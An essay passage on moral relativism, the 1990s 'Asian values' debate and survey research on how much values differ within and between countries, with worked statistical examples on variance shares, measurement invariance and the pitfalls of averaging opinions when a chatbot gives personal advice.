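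Choosing whose values to apply is harder when a person belongs to two groups that disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose religion and nation have opposite values on abortion. A relativist could say that abortion is both right and wrong for her, and that she faces a genuine dilemma. Nearly everyone belongs to several groups, so there might be a great many such dilemmas.

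Some people conclude that moral truth must be relative to each individual. Then nobody has to decide which group's standards apply to a person. But many people are drawn to relativism because it lets members of a community correct one another by shared standards, and the individual version gives that up. It also makes it hard to explain why people sometimes decide that their own values were mistaken, since it holds that accepting a value is enough to make it correct.

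The simplest way of making moral truth relative to individuals instead of cultures even rules out moral disagreement. Tersman describes Jane and Eric, who argue about eating meat. If Jane's "it's wrong" only means that she disapproves, and Eric's "it's fine" only means that he doesn't, then both statements are true and they have nothing to argue about. Assessor relativism, a more elaborate theory, avoids this result. It holds that Jane and Eric make opposite claims about the same thing and that each listener assesses both claims by her own standards, so no listener can call both of them right. But a listener whose religion and country have conflicting standards must still work out which standards are her own.

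### Dissidents

If a society's standards decide what is right, someone who rejects one of those standards seems to be wrong by definition. Every reformer would be wrong until the majority agreed with them, because the majority could never be mistaken about morality.

Relativists can partly answer this by distinguishing what most people in a society believe from what their fundamental standards imply. Before the Civil War, opponents of slavery could appeal to values that many Americans already held, and so could be right by American standards even though most Americans disagreed with them. This answer works for reformers who hold a society to its own ideals, but not for those who, like the French revolutionaries, want new ones.

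Another answer gives authority to the standards that reasonable and well-informed members of a culture would accept. A dissident can then be right if her neighbours are ignorant or confused. But if people's agreement has authority because they are reasonable and well informed, outsiders who are reasonable and well informed should count too. Relativism then becomes universalism, because the standards no longer depend on who belongs to the culture.

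A different problem with Harman's implicit agreement is that a few powerful people may have set its terms. A woman with no income of her own may be prudent to go along with the rules about marriage, but that hardly shows that the rules have authority over her.

Wong's view is better for these people because it limits which moralities can be true. Given what human beings are like, a true morality has to promote cooperation and let individuals flourish. More than one morality can do this, so more than one can be true. A dissident could argue that her society's marriage rules ruin the lives of many daughters, and she could be right even if every neighbour disagreed. However, these limits apply to everyone, so Wong is a relativist only within them. Where several arrangements would allow people to flourish, he leaves the choice to each society's culture, and the dissident can then ask who in that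 culture gets to choose.

### Learning from another society

People sometimes come to believe that another society handles something better than their own does. If "right" means "in keeping with our standards", it's hard to see how adopting a foreign standard could correct a mistake rather than just make a change.

Carol Rovane, who thinks that people may live in separate moral worlds, accepts that learning and teaching between those worlds might be impossible. She would then have to explain what people are doing when they seem to learn from one another. A relativist in the style of the philosopher Richard Rorty would say that people who adopt a new value can call it progress by the standards they now hold, and that no one can ever judge progress any other way. This view is consistent but not very reassuring, because people who changed in the opposite direction could say the same.

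Wong's answer is more convincing. He argues that true moralities usually share many values but rank them differently. Someone who puts family first may also care about freedom, and can see what people gain where freedom comes first. Wong uses the term "moral ambivalence" for disagreeing with someone while seeing that her view is reasonable, and so becoming less sure that one's own is uniquely right. He also thinks that any adequate morality includes "accommodation", which means living peacefully with people one disagrees with, learning from them and compromising. He bases this on the purpose that all moralities share, which is the part of his theory that is not relativist. His argument also depends on overlap between moralities. The version of relativism that best allows for learning is therefore one that largely drops the distinctness assumption.

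### How cultural distance changes people's judgements

Philosophers have often assumed that ordinary people are not relativists. In early experiments, researchers described two people who disagreed about whether something was wrong, and most participants said one of them had to be mistaken. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that participants said this because they imagined two people much like themselves.

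To test this, they gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York short descriptions of two acts. In one, a man called Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, Dylan tries out a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and somebody else thinks it is permissible. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that at least one of the two people judging it must be wrong.

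Sarkissian and colleagues randomly varied who the other person was. Some students read about Sam, an ordinary student at their own college who liked football. Others read about a Mamilon, a member of an invented Amazonian tribe. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. In a later study, 61 students at the College of Charleston judged all three.

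| Who thinks the act permissible | Baruch College (each student judged one) | College of Charleston (each student judged all three) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The more unfamiliar the other person was, the less the students insisted that somebody was wrong. The Charleston students gave different ratings even when they saw the three cases side by side, so they apparently did not regard the difference as an error. The pattern was the same but weaker among 151 students in Singapore, where the identity of the other person accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 16 per cent in New York.

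Further studies ruled out some simpler explanations. Students' answers depended on who judged the act, not on how far away it was committed. Sarkissian and colleagues told some participants that the killer was American and others that he was Algerian, and this made no overall difference. Nor did students think that anything could be true for a Mamilon. When a Mamilon believed that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, or that pasta grows on trees, they mostly said that someone had to be wrong, with an average of 5.5. The average was 3.3 for moral disagreements about robbing a charity and breaking a promise to a sick child's parent.

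In the last study, the researchers separated being correct from having good reasons. Students tended to disagree that either the classmate's or the Mamilon's moral belief must be incorrect (2.9), but they were more inclined to agree that at least one of the two must lack a good reason for it (4.4). Critics of relativist tolerance call it patronising because it exempts other people's beliefs from scrutiny instead of taking them seriously. These answers fit that complaint fairly well, although only about 22 students answered each version of the question.

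The experiments are less informative about whether people assume that cultures are uniform. Sarkissian and colleagues described the Mamilons as an isolated tribe that had preserved a traditional warrior culture, with values quite different from those of the surrounding society. This description made the tribe distinct and suggested that its members shared long-held values. Students then judged the opinion of one Mamilon. They may have taken him to speak for the whole tribe, but the researchers didn't ask them. An obvious further test would be a disagreement between two Mamilons, one of whom thinks that Horace did wrong. Another would be to tell students that half the tribe condemns the killing. If their answers then moved back towards those about Sam, it would suggest that people had been excusing the Mamilon partly because they thought his whole tribe agreed with him.

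The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people are more likely to regard a moral issue as having an objective answer when they think there is a consensus about it. This correlation may mean that perceived agreement influences their view, but people who feel sure of an answer may instead overestimate how many others share it. The average for the Mamilon was slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Cultural distance made the students more relativist, but it didn't make most of them firm relativists. Surveys of what people think about moral truth also can't establish whether relativism is correct.

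### The "Asian values" debate

In the 1990s several Asian governments used something like the argument from cultural difference in diplomacy. Singapore's foreign minister told a United Nations conference in Vienna in 1993 that appeals to universal human rights could do harm if people used them to hide "the reality of diversity". He was appealing only to diversity between societies. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that individuals must put the state's rights before their own. The general claim was that Asians care more than Westerners about order and discipline and less about freedom, so civil and political rights matter less in Asia.

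Some of the governments' arguments did not depend on their people's culture or values. HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Human Rights and the Asian Perspective* (1997) quotes China's representative in Vienna, who argued that economic development should come first where people lack food and clothing. Singapore's government added that development requires order and stability. In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen replies that Singapore and China grew fast under authoritarian governments, but Botswana grew fast as a democracy, and statistical studies found no clear relation, positive or negative, between authoritarian rule and growth. He adds that the policies that explain East Asia's growth, such as schooling and land reform, do not require authoritarian rule.

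Sen first replies to the cultural claim by pointing out that about 60 per cent of the world's people lived in Asia, and he denies that any values set them apart from the rest of humanity. The claim's advocates mostly meant East Asia. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister and the best-known advocate, listed Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam and distinguished them from Southeast Asia, which, taken literally, leaves out Singapore. Even within one country on his list, people can't be sorted into separate religious groups. The almanac Sen used listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among 124 million Japanese, so at least 81 million people were counted as both.

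Sen rightly doesn't think this variety settles the matter, because diverse peoples can still have something in common. Asians might all take better care of their elderly parents than Westerners do, for instance, and they might all distrust freedom. So he looks for arguments for freedom and tolerance in Asian traditions. He expects to find only parts of the modern idea, since nobody anywhere held the whole of it until recently. Aristotle valued freedom highly, but not for women or slaves. Kautilya, an Indian political writer of the same century, protected the liberty of the upper classes but accepted slavery for others.

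In the third century BC, the emperor Ashoka used inscriptions carved across India to tell people to honour one another's sects. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar decreed that anyone could adopt whatever religion he pleased. Confucius, whom the advocates of Asian values often invoked, advised a man who served a prince to tell him the truth even if it gave offence. He also thought that a son should cover up for a father who had stolen a sheep. The advocates wanted both loyalty to the family and obedience to the state, but the two conflict in the son's case.

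Members of the same family also disagreed. Akbar's great-grandson Aurangzeb persecuted Hindus, but his brother had helped translate Hindu scriptures into Persian. Aurangzeb's son rebelled against him, allied himself with Hindu kingdoms and wrote to him in protest.

A defender of Asian values could fairly object that emperors and philosophers are a poor sample. Sen's examples show that some Asians argued for tolerance long before they could have learned it from the modern West. They do not show how many others agreed, and they are even weaker evidence of what most Asians wanted in 1993, which would take surveys to establish. But they are enough to refute the stronger claim that freedom is a foreign idea in Asia. Sen's case for rights also does not depend on how many people agree with it. He holds that each person has human rights simply as a human being, so a majority that prefers order cannot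 give up somebody else's right not to be tortured.

Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, was one of the defenders and published several articles in the 1990s with titles such as "Asia's Different Standard". In a 2014 speech, part of which the news site Mothership published as *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason*, he described "Asia" as a political concept and not just a geographic one. The site summed up the reason for the debate as "for Greater Asia to take the heat off China". This suggests that at least one of those who spoke for Asia understood the group as partly a diplomatic project, which is close to what Narayan says about the names of cultures. It does not refute the claim about values, because a government can have a strategic motive for saying something true.

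### Condemning everyone and excusing everything

People who accepted the official account of Asian values could draw opposite conclusions from it. Some Westerners concluded that Asians had no tradition of freedom and needed the West to supply one. Others concluded that nobody should object when an Asian government jailed its critics, since Asians had different priorities. Sen notes that "Asian authoritarians and Western chauvinists" held the same view of the facts. Both groups overlooked the jailed critics, who were also Asian. Kim Dae Jung, a South Korean opposition leader who later became president, rejected the official account in his reply to Lee Kuan Yew, *Is Culture Destiny? The Myth of Asia's Anti-Democratic Values*.

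Each mistake can also make the other more likely. *What Asians Think About the West's Response to the Human Rights Debate* (1996), from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, reports that Western pressure over human rights often came with threats of sanctions, and that many people took it as "a slap in the Asian face". When criticism of a government sounds like criticism of a people, the government can answer on the people's behalf, and its critics at home begin to look disloyal.

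One of Akbar's decrees is a smaller case, closer to the question about marriage. Along with granting freedom of religion, he ordered that a young Hindu woman who left home for a Muslim lover be returned by force to her father's family. Someone who condemns "the Indians" for this condemns the young woman along with the emperor. Excusing the order because Indians of the time accepted it overlooks the fact that she had run away. A critic can object to the order and to the people who enforced it without making either mistake. Neither her running away nor universal approval would settle whether the order was wrong, which depends on what it did to her and what her father could reasonably ask.

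## How much values differ within and between countries

Surveys can show how many people hold a value, which Sen's examples of tolerance in Asia could not, but social scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from surveys. Inglehart and Welzel, who built the cultural map, wrote in 2010 that differences between countries "dwarf" the differences within them. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Taras, Steel and Kirkman estimated that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Whether the two claims conflict depends on what a percentage of variation measures.

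### Splitting variation into two parts

Take two invented countries with four people each. Everyone rates from 0 to 10 how important it is to obey one's parents.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Country B | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All eight people | 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 8 | 5 | 5 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Everyone in Country A is 2 points from the country's mean of 6, so the variance there is 2² = 4, and Country B's is the same. The variance across all eight people is 5. The extra 1 comes from the gap between the countries, since each country's mean is 1 point from the overall mean. So 20 per cent of the variance is between the countries, and the rest is within them.

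For any number of countries the formula is:

total variance = Σ pⱼ(mⱼ − m)² + Σ pⱼvⱼ

Here pⱼ is country j's share of all people, mⱼ is its average, vⱼ is the variance among its people, and m is the average across all people. The left sum is the between-country part and the right sum is the within-country part. The country share is the between-country part divided by the total, and researchers usually estimate it with a statistic called the intraclass correlation.

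The same calculation works for two large populations of equal size instead of eight people. Each population has a bell-shaped spread of scores with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1. If their averages are d apart, each average lies d/2 from the overall average, so the country share is d²/(d² + 4). When that share is 20 per cent, d is 1, which means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

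The two bell curves cross halfway between the averages. About 31 per cent of each population lies beyond that point, on the other population's side, so the curves overlap by about 62 per cent. If someone picks one person at random from each population, the difference between their scores has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The person from the higher-scoring population therefore comes out ahead about 76 per cent of the time. (Among the eight people in the table, it happens in 12 of the 16 possible pairs.)

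The same calculation works for other shares. Researchers have published estimates of the country share from about 2 per cent to 36 per cent.

| Country share | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Overlap | Random person from the higher group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.29 | 89% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.67 | 74% | 68% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 62% | 76% |
| 36% | 1.50 | 45% | 86% |

Real surveys cover many countries, and the country share depends heavily on which ones, even for a single question. For the question about making one's parents proud, the International Household Survey Network's counts give a country share of 45 per cent for Egypt and Czechia, 5 per cent for the United States and Czechia, and 33 per cent for all three together, with each country weighted equally.

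Some countries can also differ greatly even when differences between countries account for a modest share of all variation. Suppose that the averages of 60 countries follow a bell curve and account for 20 per cent of all variation. Two countries picked at random would differ on average by a little over half the standard deviation within a country, but the highest and lowest would be about 2.3 standard deviations apart, and their populations would overlap by only a quarter. Comparing countries at the far corners of a cultural map will therefore show enormous differences, while comparing two from the middle will show mostly overlap. This partly explains why people who work with the same kind of data can disagree about how to interpret it.

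### Which values differ most

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used theory of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much countries differ in the priority people give to such values, and how much people within a country agree on those priorities. They used three data sets, each with a different measure of values.

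| Questionnaire | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relationships and competence, and they agreed about this within countries too. Students in different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, so student samples could understate national differences, but that can't explain the results from the two sets of representative samples.

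Fischer and Schwartz found that only conformity values showed the pattern expected if a culture were a system of shared meanings. In Schwartz's theory, conformity includes obedience and honouring one's parents. The woman who asked a chatbot about marriage was therefore asking about one of the few areas where knowing her country may be relatively informative about her values.

People who share the same priorities can still disagree a good deal about what is right. People in two countries may rank freedom and family loyalty far above wealth, yet disagree about what a daughter should do when freedom and loyalty conflict.

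A newer analysis, *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025), covers many more parts of life. It uses 243 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, answered by 87,882 people in 59 countries, and a larger version adds the European Values Study to reach 88 countries. Answers about religion, sexuality, social capital (the ties and trust between people) and outsiders varied a lot between countries. Answers about the economy, science and technology, membership of organisations, and the qualities people want in children varied less. The last result matters for the cultural map, which uses an index of those qualities.

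An earlier study by Saucier and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern. They asked over 8,000 people in 30 countries, mostly students, about nearly 50 topics. Countries differed most on matters such as religion, family roles, living arrangements and ethnic nationalism, and less on the general values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. A finding about values in general may therefore understate how much nationality matters for a question about marriage.

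Researchers also disagree about how big a share must be to count as large. *Progressing Discourse* treats an intraclass correlation above 15 per cent as a high clustering effect, so 20 per cent would be a strong country effect. But it also divides the between-country correlation by the within-country one, and attributes the variation mainly to individuals if the ratio is below 0.58. A 20 per cent share gives a ratio of √(0.2/0.8), or 0.5, so by this second test the variation would be mainly individual.

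### Occupation, wealth and other groupings

Even if countries leave most variation unexplained, another way of grouping people might do no better. Taras, Steel and Kirkman tested this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Their 558 studies all used the framework of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared employees of the computer company IBM in many countries. It has four dimensions:

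- power distance, or how far people accept unequal power as normal;
- individualism, as opposed to loyalty to a close group;
- masculinity, Hofstede's name for putting competition and success above care and quality of life;
- uncertainty avoidance, or how nervous people get in unclear situations.

Countries accounted for 16 to 21 per cent of the variation, depending on the dimension. Taras and colleagues then sorted the same data in other ways.

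| Grouping | How much variation it captured |
|---|---|
| Occupation, in seven categories | About half for power distance, and more than country for individualism, but only 12.8% for masculinity, against 18.5% for country |
| Education and decade of birth | Somewhat less than country for power distance and uncertainty avoidance |
| Age and gender | Almost none |
| A country's economic freedom or long-term unemployment | Close to half for power distance |
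| A country's level of corruption | Close to half for uncertainty avoidance |

The comparison favored country because there were 32 countries and regions but only five to ten categories in most other groupings, and a finer division tends to capture more variation (if every person were a separate group, the groups would capture all of it). Taras and colleagues therefore also compared F-statistics, which take the number of groups into account. Occupation had a higher F-statistic than country even for masculinity (18.3 against 6.2).

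Taras and colleagues also used a computer to find the groups that best fit the data, without setting the number in advance. It never found more than eight. For individualism it found four, which followed wealth more than geography, with richer people more individualist. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They apply this only to the kind of values Hofstede studied, not to language, food or traditions.

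Their case against grouping people by country is weaker than it looks, because economic freedom, unemployment and corruption are themselves characteristics of countries. If each country had one unchanging score for freedom, every freedom category would be a group of countries, and sorting people by freedom could hardly capture more variation than sorting them by country. The advantage of sorting by freedom presumably comes from something else, such as changes in a country's score over the decades or differences in which samples had the necessary data. In any case, a difference between people in free countries and people in unfree ones isn't evidence that countries are unimportant.

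The 32 "countries" also include some large groups of countries. Taras and colleagues had too little data on many places, so they combined the Arab countries into one unit, the former Soviet republics into another, and all of Africa except South Africa into a third. Any difference between Kenya and Senegal then counts as variation within a country, which makes the share of variation between countries look smaller.

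Finally, each data point was the average of a sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers. The 80 per cent therefore describes how much samples from the same country differ from one another. It isn't a direct estimate of how much individuals differ, although people usually read it that way. The variation between samples is still a serious problem for anyone who takes a few hundred students to represent a nation.

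Country tends to account for an even smaller share of the variation in individuals' answers to single questions. Taras and colleagues report that Hofstede himself attributed only 4.2 per cent of the variation in his survey responses to country, and that a later re-analysis of his data put the figure at 1 to 7 per cent. In *Culture as a consequence*, an earlier meta-analysis of 508 studies, Steel and Taras (2010) attributed up to 90 per cent of the variation to differences within countries.

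### Culture as a pressure on people

Schwartz can accept all these figures because he argues that a society's culture is a latent pressure on its members, rather than the average of their opinions. Researchers cannot observe this pressure directly, so they have to infer it from its effects. People encounter it in laws, schoolbooks, advertisements and their employers' expectations. Average opinion is one sign of the pressure, but individuals respond to it differently because they differ in temperament and experience.

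On this view, a country could have a powerful culture even if its people disagreed a lot. Everyone in a town might know that daughters are supposed to consult their parents, and a daughter who didn't might have to explain herself to her aunts, neighbours and boss. A survey could still find that the daughters' personal values vary widely. This fits Patten's view of a culture as a shared upbringing.

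The reply can be tested, because it predicts that people should agree more where the pressure is stronger. Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth (2017), in *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006*, offer a rough check. They took ratings of how "tight" countries are, meaning how strict their social norms are and how little they tolerate deviance, from a 2011 study by the psychologist Michele Gelfand and 44 co-authors. They compared these ratings with how much people within each country differed on Schwartz's values. Tighter countries had less spread, as Schwartz's account would predict, with a correlation of −0.58. Tightness alone therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in spread, and Beugelsdijk and colleagues call the comparison only an illustration.

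His account also raises a problem for people who use country scores. If culture is a pressure on people, then a country's culture score describes the pressure its people face rather than what they value.

### How noise makes countries look less important

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend the study of nations more directly. They use the title to answer critics who treat such study as a bad habit, and the subtitle to compare national culture to a gravitational field. They say culture is collective by definition, so focusing on differences between individuals misses the subject. They also appeal to what they call the "miracle of aggregation", in which averaging many people's answers removes random noise.

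Random errors in survey answers make people within a country look more different from one another than they are. A woman who agrees on Monday that she wants to make her parents proud might strongly agree on Friday, tick the wrong box, or misunderstand the question. These errors add almost nothing to the variation between countries, because they largely cancel out when a national average is taken over a sample of 1,200 people.

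Write B for the variation between countries, W for the real variation within them and E for random error. A survey then gives a country share of:

B / (B + W + E)

Suppose the variation between countries (B) is 20, the variation within countries (W) is 40 and measurement error (E) is 40. The measured country share is 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. Without the error it would be 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. Researchers can correct for this if they know a measure's reliability, which is the proportion of the total variation that isn't error. Here the reliability is 0.6, and 0.20 divided by 0.6 gives 0.33.

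Value surveys are especially prone to noise because they have to be short. The European Social Survey measures nine of its ten values with two questions each and the tenth, universalism, with three, according to scoring instructions from the German social science institute GESIS. Hofstede's figure of 4.2 per cent came from answers to survey questions, so noise is probably part of the reason it is so low.

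Correcting for unreliability would raise the share of variation between countries less in the meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues. They did not make this correction, because most of the original studies hadn't reported reliability. But their data points were averages of whole samples, so much of the random error had already cancelled out. The remaining variation within countries came mostly from real differences between the samples, along with differences in how researchers ran the studies.

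Averaging can also remove too much. A woman who has thought hard about marriage and disagrees with her neighbours contributes to W, not to E, because her answer would be the same next week. Akaliyski and colleagues speak of removing "random noise and arbitrary variation", but averaging also removes considered disagreement like hers. To separate dissent from error, researchers would have to interview the same people more than once, or ask about the same value in several ways.

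Akaliyski and colleagues found that once they averaged people's answers by town and region, nations captured most of the remaining variation, and other ways of grouping people added little. Averaging guarantees part of this result. For example, suppose countries account for 20 per cent of the variation in individual answers. If researchers divide each country into towns at random and average the answers of 50 people in each town, the variation within countries falls from 80 to 80/50, or 1.6, while the variation between countries stays at 20. The country share rises to 93 per cent, although no individual's answers have changed.

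But real towns are not random samples of a country. A mining town and a university town might have had very different averages, and differences between countries would then have explained much less of the variation. Akaliyski and colleagues therefore showed that places within a country resemble one another, but not that the people within those places do.

### Do regions and ethnic groups cluster by nation?

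In 2012, Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede tested whether national culture is real by checking whether regions of the same country have similar average values. They used a computer to group 299 regions in 28 countries by their average answers to 26 World Values Survey questions, without using information about national borders. *Clustering of 316 European Regions on Measures of Values* (2013), a follow-up, reports that in the earlier study, regions in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the English-speaking world tended to form distinct national clusters.

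Africa was the hardest test, because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for who lived there. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Yet 58 of the 64 African regions in Minkov and Hofstede's data clustered with the rest of their country, according to *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (van Pinxteren, 2019).

This is good evidence that national borders matter, but it doesn't show that people within them are alike, since regional averages can be very stable even when individuals vary widely. If two countries' averages on some question were only 0.3 standard deviations apart, nationality would account for about 2 per cent of the variation. But if regions within each country didn't really differ, averages from 200 people per region would hardly ever put a region in the wrong country. With 26 questions, sorting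 the regions would be even easier for the computer.

Van Pinxteren objects to the regions themselves. Governments draw them for their own reasons. Minkov and Hofstede had 12 regions for Rwanda, which is small and homogeneous, but only five for Ethiopia, which is large and diverse. Suppose a country has two regions, and two ethnic groups with opposite values live in equal numbers in each. Both regions will have the same average, so the country will look uniform.

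He therefore repeated the test with ethnic and language groups, using 2014 and 2015 interviews from the Afrobarometer, a survey of 35 African countries. Five countries appear in both studies.

| Country | Regions in the largest cluster (Minkov and Hofstede) | Ethnolinguistic groups in the largest cluster (van Pinxteren) |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Ghana | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
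| Mali | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| South Africa | 9 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Zambia | 6 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 41 of 47 (87%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

In 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 of 187 groups (67 per cent) clustered with others from their own country. In ten of these countries, every group did. South Africa's largest cluster contained white speakers of Afrikaans and English along with Xhosa, Tswana and Venda people, although the law had kept them apart until the 1990s. In Uganda, by contrast, no more than three of the 14 groups clustered together. Van Pinxteren concludes that no single pattern fits the whole continent.

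His results may slightly overstate how much people in the same country share values. The Afrobarometer mostly asks about democracy and government, and people who live under the same government may give similar answers because they are judging the same officials. Still, two-thirds is a high figure for countries whose borders have such a history, and it suggests that states can make people more alike over a few generations. It also means that a national score would misrepresent the averages of a third of these groups, and that doesn't include the differences within each group.

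Beugelsdijk and colleagues agree that it is too simple to equate country with culture, but think it would be rash to abandon countries altogether. They add a practical reason for comparing countries, which is that a company expanding abroad faces new laws, regulators and customers, so researchers who study such companies need those comparisons. This is persuasive for their own field, but it applies less to a chatbot that gives personal advice, because users can tell it about themselves.

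### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

All of these comparisons assume that people in different countries understand the questions the same way. Researchers call this property measurement invariance, and they usually test for three increasingly strict levels of it.

1. *Configural invariance*: the same questions belong together everywhere. If wanting to please one's parents goes with respect for tradition in one country and with personal ambition in another, it doesn't measure the same value in both.
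2. *Metric invariance*: a given change in the underlying value changes people's answers by the same amount everywhere.
3. *Scalar invariance*: people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer on average, whichever country they live in.

*Bringing Values Back In* describes a test of whether the European Social Survey's 21 value questions work alike in 20 countries, using representative samples from 2002–3. Metric invariance is enough to compare how a value relates to something else, for instance whether religious people are more traditional in both Spain and Sweden. Comparing the two countries' averages also requires scalar invariance, and researchers who compare many countries at once often find that it fails.

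Such a failure can make countries appear to differ in their values when they don't. For example, people in two countries might hold the same values, but in one country it is polite to agree with an interviewer. If politeness raises everyone's answers there by one standard deviation, the survey will show a country share of 20 per cent.

The error can also hide a real difference. People may rate themselves by comparison with those around them, which psychologists call a reference-group effect. A woman who consults her parents about everything might call herself only moderately obedient if all her friends do the same. A woman elsewhere who phones home once a week might call herself very obedient. Their countries would then look more similar than they are. So a failure of invariance undermines both the claim that countries differ greatly and the claim that they hardly differ.

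Estimates of variation within countries have the same weakness, although researchers discuss it less. A farmer and a banker in the same country may also understand "making my parents proud" differently, which could account for part of the 80 per cent.

Researchers can partly correct for these problems. GESIS recommends subtracting each person's average rating from all their answers, so that somebody who agrees with everything no longer appears to value everything highly. This corrects for differences in how people use the scale, but not for words whose meaning changes in translation. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether response styles or reference-group effects could explain their results and ruled both out, which makes their finding of broad consensus more credible than one based only on comparing averages.

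### What follows from an 80/20 split

Suppose that differences between countries really do account for 20 per cent of the variance in answers to the woman's question, with no noise or misunderstanding. Someone who knew nothing about her would do best to guess the overall average. Knowing her country would let them guess the national average instead, which would reduce their typical error by only about 11 per cent, because that error is proportional to the square root of the remaining variance, and √0.8 is about 0.89.

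That is a real improvement, and countries still matter despite the 80 per cent. When the averages of two populations are a full standard deviation apart, a bookseller, a school or a health service may have good reason to plan differently for each. With samples of a thousand or more, researchers can also be confident about which average is higher. But treating the average as a description of each member would be an ecological fallacy, an inference about individuals from figures that hold only for groups. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, criticises a similar step from a nation to the groups within it, the inference that industrial relations in the United States must be aggressive because the country scores as "masculine".

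The 80 per cent of variation within countries includes differences between classes, religions, generations and regions, as well as between individuals. Some of these group differences may be as stable as differences between nations. The 20 per cent between countries can't all be attributed to national culture, since countries also differ in wealth, schooling and political freedom. Taras and colleagues think that a Chinese villager is likely to be more collectivist than somebody in lower Manhattan because of how the two live, not because they are on different continents. Splitting the variation this way can't settle whether they are right, because it doesn't show what caused the differences.

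The size of the split also doesn't justify replacing nationality with another label. Occupation predicted power distance well but masculinity poorly, and gender was a poor predictor of every dimension in Hofstede's framework. A developer who stopped assuming that the woman thinks like her compatriots, and instead assumed that she thinks like other nurses or other women, would need separate evidence that occupation or gender predicts views about marriage.

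Even the best of these groupings is a poor substitute for a person's own answer. A developer can record the full spread of opinion in her country instead of the average, which would at least indicate how unsure the chatbot should be about her views. But the chatbot is talking to her, and it can learn more by asking what she thinks of her parents' wishes than by looking up what other people think.

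## What is lost when values are added up by group

A country score, a majority vote and a reward model all turn many people's answers into one result. Researchers call this aggregation. Each method loses some of the information in those answers, and small invented examples are enough to show what is lost.

### Averages and majorities

Suppose people in two countries say who should choose a woman's husband, on a scale from 1 (her parents) to 5 (the woman herself). Everyone in the first country answers 3. In the second, half answer 1 and half answer 5. Both averages are 3, so a chatbot that goes by the average would recommend the same compromise in both countries, even though it would suit nobody in the second.

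Publishing the standard deviation along with the average would distinguish these two countries, whose standard deviations are 0 and 2, but it doesn't always help. If a fifth of the people choose each number from 1 to 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Both figures are the same if a quarter answer 1, half answer 3 and a quarter answer 5. To distinguish these two populations, readers need the share of people who gave each answer.

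*A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) points out that when psychologists combine several questions into one score, they first check that people's answers to them go together, and drop the questions that don't fit. They don't usually make a similar check on the people in a country before averaging them. The resulting average describes what the paper calls a "fictitious middle individual".

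Giving each country one vote can also mislead by letting a minority view win. Suppose that in three countries of 100 people each, 51, 51 and 5 people respectively think parents should choose. Parental choice wins by two countries to one, although only 107 of the 300 people support it. With more countries, an even smaller minority can win. Among 101 countries of 101 people each, 51 supporters in each of 51 countries are enough, which is 2,601 people out of 10,201, or about a quarter.

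Picking a single winner can also hide agreement. For example, 70 people in 100 might accept the advice "talk to your parents, then decide" and 65 might accept "decide for yourself", with many accepting either. If each person can choose only one, the less popular answer looks like a minority view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 321 cases in which people gave their preferences among a model's responses, and found that keeping only the majority's winner often discarded other responses that a majority had also accepted. Some of the apparent agreement on a single answer may therefore come from rating formats that allow only one choice.

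### Combinations of groups

A developer who distrusts national averages might break survey answers down by age and place. In a hypothetical country with equal numbers of young urban, young rural, old urban and old rural people, a survey asks whether a married couple should live with the husband's parents. The young urban people mostly say yes because they can't afford the rent, and the old rural people mostly say yes because it is the custom.

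| In favour | Urban | Rural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Old | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Young and old people each split evenly on the question, and so do urban and rural people. A researcher who looked at age and place separately would conclude that neither made any difference, but someone who knew both a person's age and where she lived could guess her answer correctly nine times out of ten.

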